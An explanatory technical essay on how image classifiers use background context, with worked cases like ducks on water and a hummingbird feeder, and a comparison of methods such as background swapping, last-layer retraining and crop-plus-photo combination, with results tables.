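Someone using a particular classifier for a particular purpose doesn't need to know the overall share. They can usually decide what to do about a single cue by answering five questions.

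1. **Does the cue come from the world or from how people collected the photographs?** Ducks swim whether or not anyone photographs them, but a logo appears because of where a picture came from. The answer is only a first guess at whether the cue will last. A habitat cue can disappear when a camera points only at water, and a collection cue can persist if the new photographs come from the same source.

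2. **Does it persist in new data?** Check this on a labelled sample from the intended source, as for any distribution shift. If the cue no longer separates similar classes, it has no value there, whatever its origin.

3. **Does it override a clear object?** Test it with objects that people recognise easily. A cue that fails may still be useful if the classifier can learn to give it less weight.

4. **Does it trigger the class when the object is absent?** Test photographs that show only the cue, and estimate how often such photographs will occur in use. The result matters little if every photograph contains one of the objects, but a great deal if most are empty.

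5. **What does an error cost?** Suppose that per 1,000 photographs the cue corrects a errors that cost A each and causes b errors that cost B each. It is worth using if a × A is greater than b × B. Two cues with the same effect on accuracy can therefore deserve different treatment.

#### Water behind a duck

This cue reflects a real association between ducks and water, although photographers may exaggerate it. It should persist in most collections of wildlife photographs, where it helps distinguish ducks from woodland birds but not from other waterbirds. Given the result for the drake, it may fail the third question, so the classifier needs a test with ducks on lawns and land birds beside ponds. Pictures of water with no bird in them are a problem mainly for automatic cameras. If the classifier recognises clearly visible birds on the wrong background, water is worth keeping as evidence for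 birds that are hard to see. If it doesn't, it is giving a legitimate cue too much weight.

#### A picture agency's watermark

If many training photographs of one class carry the same agency's watermark, that cue comes entirely from how the photographs were collected. Singla and colleagues mention a similar case in medicine, where a network for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise hospitals, for example from a metal token on the X-ray, and did poorly on images from new hospitals.

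A watermark is unusually easy to test because anyone can add it to other photographs without cutting out an object. If adding it changes the model's label on clear pictures of other classes, the cue fails the third question. The watermark might still predict the label in the agency's own archive, but it could stop doing so without warning if the agency changes its logo or its photographers cover a new subject. The gain is rarely worth that risk, so it is usually better to remove the watermark or make it uninformative during training.

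#### A feeder in front of a garden camera

Feeders appear in web photographs of hummingbirds both because the birds visit them and because photographers wait for the birds there. A feeder in a web photograph is therefore good evidence for a hummingbird. But a fixed camera pointed at a feeder records it in every frame, with or without a bird, so the feeder no longer helps distinguish hummingbirds from bees or from an empty scene.

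Suppose the camera takes 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show a hummingbird and 900 show only the feeder. Without the feeder cue, the classifier finds 80 of the birds. With it, the classifier finds all 100 but also reports a hummingbird in 30% of the empty pictures, which adds 270 false reports. The count of visits would then be 370 instead of 100. The classifier should ignore the feeder here, even though the cue helps it find 20 more birds.

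The decision could be different for a birdwatching club that sorts its members' photographs. Every photograph shows a bird, so none shows just an empty feeder, and the feeder may help identify a bird that is blurred or half hidden. The club would still need to check that the model correctly labels a sparrow on the feeder.

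## Choosing whether to suppress the background or combine it with the object

Testing cues one at a time is practical for a camera at a bird feeder, but not for a classifier with a thousand classes. Most methods therefore treat all backgrounds alike. Some train the network to ignore the background, whether or not it is useful, while others let the network use it but limit its influence. Each method intervenes in the training images, in the training procedure, in the last layer of a trained network, or only when someone uses the classifier.

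### Training on random backgrounds

Learning scenery that carries no information about the label does not improve a network's predictions. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a network on Mixed-Rand. The table compares that network with others trained on unedited photographs and on Mixed-Same.

| Test images | Trained on Original | Trained on Mixed-Same | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
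| Original | 85.95% | 75.01% | 73.23% |
| Mixed-Same | 73.80% | 74.40% | 71.33% |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.58% | 51.36% | 71.53% |
| Mixed-Next | 48.77% | 45.41% | 71.09% |

Training on Mixed-Rand instead of Original raised accuracy by 18.0 points on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 points on Mixed-Next, and the background gap disappeared. (The paper's text gives the first gain as 17.3 points, but its full results give 17.95.) Training on pasted objects can't explain these gains, because the Mixed-Same network was also trained on them and did slightly worse than the Original network on both test sets.

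The cost, as described earlier, was 12.7 points on unedited photographs, only 1.8 of them from making the backgrounds random.

Whether to train on Mixed-Rand depends on the share of photographs with uninformative backgrounds, m. If the accuracies in the table carry over, training on Mixed-Rand improves overall accuracy when 18.0 × m is greater than 12.7 × (1 − m), so m must exceed about 41%. The real threshold is probably higher, because compositing artefacts also lower the Original network's score on Mixed-Rand. If the composites were so convincing that only the 1.8-point loss remained, the threshold would fall to about 9%.

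The method also needs a mask for every training object, which limited Xiao and colleagues to photographs with bounding boxes.

### Automated background swapping

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) use a four-step method to reduce the labelling needed for such composites.

1. **Train a detector.** A person divides a few hundred training images into a 16 × 16 grid and marks the squares that contain the object. A small network learns from these to find the object in all the other training images. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 of the 4,795 training images in a little over four hours.
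2. **Separate object and background.** The detector makes two masks with different thresholds. The mask for the cut-out leaves as little scenery as possible around the object, and the mask for the background removes every square that might contain part of the object.
3. **Fill the hole.** An inpainting network completes the background.
4. **Paste.** During training, the software rotates, resizes and moves each cut-out, then pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

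The researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, which for Waterbirds is a network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and scenery. The training set contains 240 exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and scenery, such as waterbirds on land. The table gives results with and without these exceptions.

| Method | Worst group, with exceptions | All test images, with exceptions | Worst group, without exceptions | All test images, without exceptions |
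|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Background swapping | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Background swapping hardly needs training images that break the usual link between object and background, because it creates them. On a synthetic vehicle dataset that also had no such images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%, or to 90.1% with accurate masks. Swapping helped less where the training images already broke the link. On the easiest task in Spawrious, a dataset of generated dog pictures, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with swapping, about the same as with ordinary training (89.1%).

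The quality of the inpainting mattered little. Filling the hole left by the bird with the background's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 2 points. Oversized masks also did little harm, but undersized masks lowered accuracy sharply, presumably because they left parts of the bird in the background image.

Roder and Schweighofer did not test the method on ImageNet, where many photographs show several objects and the detector would have to find the labeled one. The method could also lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, as Mixed-Rand training does. The Waterbirds results don't measure any such loss, because the researchers did not weight the test groups to match the training set, in which 95% of the birds have the expected scenery.

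Some chat models that accept images can follow an instruction to ignore the background, which requires no training. When Roder and Schweighofer gave Qwen3-VL this instruction, its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 70.6%, much higher than without the instruction but still more than 20 points below the swapping method.

### Core risk minimization

Instead of replacing the background, Singla and colleagues add random noise to it during training. They call the method core risk minimization. For an image x, the network trains on

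x* = x + z × (1 − c)

where z is noise and c is a mask with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. The object stays sharp while the noise obscures its surroundings. If no mask is available, the researchers set c to 1 everywhere, which leaves the photograph unchanged.

The masks are Salient ImageNet-1M's heatmaps of core features, which cover more than a million images but don't follow the object's outline exactly. Networks overfit to the noise when every batch contained it, so the researchers left it out of about half the training batches. They also tried penalizing the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the mask.

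| Training | Unaltered images | Noise around the object | Noise on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise only | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Penalty only | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Noise and penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

Together, the two techniques raised accuracy by almost 12 points on images with noisy backgrounds and by 0.6 points on unaltered images. The 0.6-point gain is within the variation between the four training runs.

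This is a better trade-off than Mixed-Rand offers, but on an easier problem. The test uses the same kind of noise as the training, so some of the improvement may be tolerance of noise. A noisy background also contains no evidence for a wrong class, so the result doesn't show that the network would recognise a beetle on a coral reef. The method may also have a drawback, because accuracy fell when the object was obscured (last column), which is when the background should help most. However, the results varied by about 3 points between runs.

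### Retraining only the last layer

A network may recognise an object well and still give the scenery too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* presents evidence from a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the expected background. The network had learned to tell the birds apart, with a worst-group accuracy of 94% against plain grey, but that figure was only 38.4% for the same kinds of birds in scenery.

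The researchers therefore kept all the layers that extract features and retrained only the last one, on a small set of images in which background and label were unrelated. With a network already trained on ImageNet, this takes minutes on a single graphics processor. They report large gains on the Mixed-Rand version of ImageNet-9. When they retrained on both composites and unedited photographs, accuracy on unedited photographs fell only slightly.

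The method can work only if the network has already learned to recognise the object. The Waterbirds networks were first trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds before being trained on the misleading scenery. The researchers also tested networks without this pretraining, on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. They could recover only part of the information about the vehicle when the digit and the vehicle always agreed, but almost all of it when the two agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images.

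Retraining the last layer also requires images that break the link between background and class. When Roder and Schweighofer retrained without such images, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.1%. But if the retraining images are a labelled sample from a new setting, the last layer can learn how backgrounds relate to classes there, so the same method can reweight a useful cue as well as suppress a misleading one.

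### Combining a crop with the whole photograph

*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues against treating frequent combinations of object and background as harmful "spurious correlations", because this ignores how much context contributes to recognition. The paper's method runs the classifier on both the object and the whole photograph, then chooses between the two answers. It needs no retraining or masks, but it does need an object detector and extra computing time for every photograph.

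The detector, OWLv2, draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without naming it, and gives each box an *objectness* score, w. The method keeps the box with the highest score and any others above 0.2. The classifier then labels the crop from each of these boxes with a confidence, p, and the method selects the crop with the largest w × p. The objectness score favours complete, well-framed objects, and the confidence favours objects that belong to one of the classes.

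The method uses the selected crop's answer if

w(selected crop) × p(selected crop) > w(highest) × p(whole photograph)

and the whole photograph's answer otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph shows a beagle and a bucket on a beach.

| Input | Objectness | Answer | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of the bucket | 0.50 | Bucket | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Crop of the beagle | 0.40 | Beagle | 0.90 | 0.36 |
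| Whole photograph | 0.50 (the highest score) | Seashore | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The method selects the crop of the beagle, and because 0.36 is greater than 0.30, the final answer is "beagle". If the beagle were blurred and the confidence for its crop fell to 0.70, the product would be 0.28 and the answer would be "seashore".

This method resembles the best rule in the cows and camels example, which followed the background only when the animal was unclear. It doesn't add log-odds, which would count the object twice because the object appears in both inputs. But it relies on the confidences being comparable, so a classifier that is overconfident about a misleading scene can still overrule a correct prediction from the crop.

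The table compares the whole photograph, the crop and their combination for two models: ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, a network trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2, a vision-language model. FungiTastic is a collection of fungus photographs, and separate ConvNeXt networks were trained on its crops and its whole photographs.

| Test set | ConvNeXt, whole | ConvNeXt, crop | ConvNeXt, combined | SigLIP2, whole | SigLIP2, crop | SigLIP2, combined |
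|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.35% | 82.23% | 83.38% | 82.12% | 77.15% | 82.41% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.97% | 71.93% | 72.98% | 76.15% | 71.87% | 76.83% |
| CounterAnimal, common backgrounds | 87.26% | 89.15% | 89.96% | 91.95% | 90.96% | 92.58% |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 71.62% | 77.64% | 77.69% | 82.42% | 83.02% | 84.31% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.36% | 29.99% | 25.64% | 60.93% | 64.63% | 65.87% |
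| ImageNet-R | 33.89% | 36.53% | 36.83% | 85.56% | 81.72% | 86.07% |
| ObjectNet | 25.70% | 39.25% | 37.86% | 60.68% | 59.44% | 64.00% |
| FungiTastic | 47.57% | 44.96% | 48.17% | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The combination beats the whole photograph in every row. It also beats the crop everywhere except on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet with ConvNeXt, where the crop alone does better.

On FungiTastic, the researchers replaced SigLIP2 with BioCLIP, a model for biological images. BioCLIP's accuracy was 18.58% on whole photographs and 13.64% on crops, and combining the two was slightly better than using whole photographs alone. An earlier version of the work, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024), reported that accuracy rose from 19% to 38%. Because the gain changed so much between versions, it only weakly supports the method.

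### How much of the gain comes from context?

Cropping removes background, but it also enlarges the object, and the researchers' results suggest that the enlargement is important. Classifiers are normally tested on only the central part of a photograph, but the researchers left out this central crop in their main comparison. When they restored it, without any detector, ConvNeXt's accuracy on whole photographs rose on most of the test sets.

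| Test set | Gain from a central crop | Gain from the combination | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 5.1 points | 6.1 points | 1.0 points |
| ObjectNet | 11.8 points | 12.2 points | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet-A | 3.4 points | 15.3 points | 11.9 points |

On ObjectNet, cropping to the center of the image helps almost as much as locating the object and combining two predictions. A center crop both enlarges the object and removes some of the background, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. Masking the background while keeping the object at its original size would separate them better.

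CounterAnimal gives another reason to doubt that cropping helps mainly by removing misleading scenery. ConvNeXt's accuracy is 15.6 points lower on rare backgrounds than on common ones with whole photographs, and still 11.5 points lower with crops. If scenery caused the whole gap, cropping should nearly close it. The crops keep some scenery in the corners, and the animals in the rare settings may also be harder to recognise.

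Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement also comes from just having two answers to combine. They compared four ways of choosing the crop for SigLIP2, including one large crop around all the detected objects. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 75.0% to 79.2% for the crops alone, but only from 82.2% to 82.5% when their answers were combined with those from the whole photograph. The choice of crop therefore makes little difference to the combined accuracy on ordinary photographs.

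The detector also limits the gain. On Hard ImageNet, 15 classes with strong links between object and background, the combination lowered SigLIP2's accuracy from 74.4% to 73.1%. With EVA-02, a much stronger classifier, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 90.05% to 89.29%, though it still helped on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The researchers attribute the losses to poor crops, and EVA-02 did score slightly higher than on whole photographs when they gave the detector the true label. But the label also identifies which of several objects to crop, so this score is an upper limit that users can't reach without already knowing the label.

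These label-guided crops help show where context matters. After the researchers retrained ConvNeXt on crops, it scored 85.95% on label-guided crops from ImageNet and 86.08% when they added the whole photograph. On Hard ImageNet, adding the whole photograph raised accuracy from 80.9% to 85.5%. Once the classifier had a good view of the right object, context therefore added almost nothing on average, but it added several points in classes chosen for their strong contextual cues. Some of those points may again come from having two views.

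The clearest evidence that context helps comes from habitat records rather than background pixels. FungiTastic records where and when people found each fungus. Adjusting the predictions of a network trained on crops by how often each species occurs in each habitat raised accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2%. The adjustment didn't enlarge the object or add a second view of it, so the gain must come from the habitat. This method is also close to adding log-odds. The habitat helped slightly less when the network had already seen the background (3.8 points rather than 4.2), which is consistent with the two sources overlapping. But a recorded habitat may contain more information than the visible scenery, so a photograph's background might add less.

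Janouskova and colleagues are right that context can be useful and that a frequent combination of object and background isn't harmful merely because it is frequent. Their ImageNet results support this only weakly, since most of the improvement could come from a closer or second view. Their results on Spawrious, where the dogs' backgrounds change between training and testing, show the risk of keeping context. ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole photographs and 94.3% when trained and tested on crops, but 83.0% when it combined the two.

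### Which method suits which setting

**The background stays predictive.** If the new photographs have the same links between objects and scenery as the training images, suppression discards useful evidence, so ordinary training is the sensible default. A detector may be worth adding if the objects are small, but a central crop is worth trying first. If the location or date of each photograph is known, as with the fungi, adjusting the predictions for it could help more than any change to the image.

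When the background has become less reliable, it may still be a better cue than an unclear object, so the aim is to reduce its weight. Retraining the last layer on labelled photographs from the new source does this directly, if there are enough of them. The last layer of a ResNet-50 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes has about two million weights, so a few hundred photographs are unlikely to be enough. Without enough labels, the user can combine a crop with the whole photograph and limit the background's influence. One rule in the earlier version by Janouskova and colleagues accepts the prediction from the crop whenever its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold gives the background less influence.

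**If the background now points to the wrong class**, the prediction from the whole photograph can be confident but wrong, so a rule based on confidence will sometimes choose the wrong answer, as it did on Spawrious. Cropping alone is the quickest remedy. Background swapping is stronger but requires retraining the network. With a labelled sample from the new setting, the user can instead retrain the last layer to learn the background's reversed meaning, which is worthwhile only if the reversal is likely to last.

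**The setting is unknown.** A user who can't sample the new photographs can find the test set where each method falls furthest behind the best one, then compare those gaps. The table shows them for the whole photograph, the crop and their combination, across the seven ImageNet-type sets above, Hard ImageNet and a cleaned-up version of ImageNet's validation set.

| Model | Whole photograph | Crop | Combined |
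|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 19.6 points (ImageNet-A) | 4.9 points (Hard ImageNet) | 4.4 points (ImageNet-A) |
| SigLIP2 | 4.9 points (ImageNet-A) | 17.1 points (Hard ImageNet) | 1.3 points (Hard ImageNet) |

The combination has the smallest worst-case shortfall for both models, which makes it a reasonable choice when nothing is known about the backgrounds. However, none of these nine sets fully reverses the link between object and scenery. On Spawrious, the combination fell 11.4 points short of the crop. If a confident error caused by scenery would be much worse than a missed object, suppressing the background is the better choice, despite lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.
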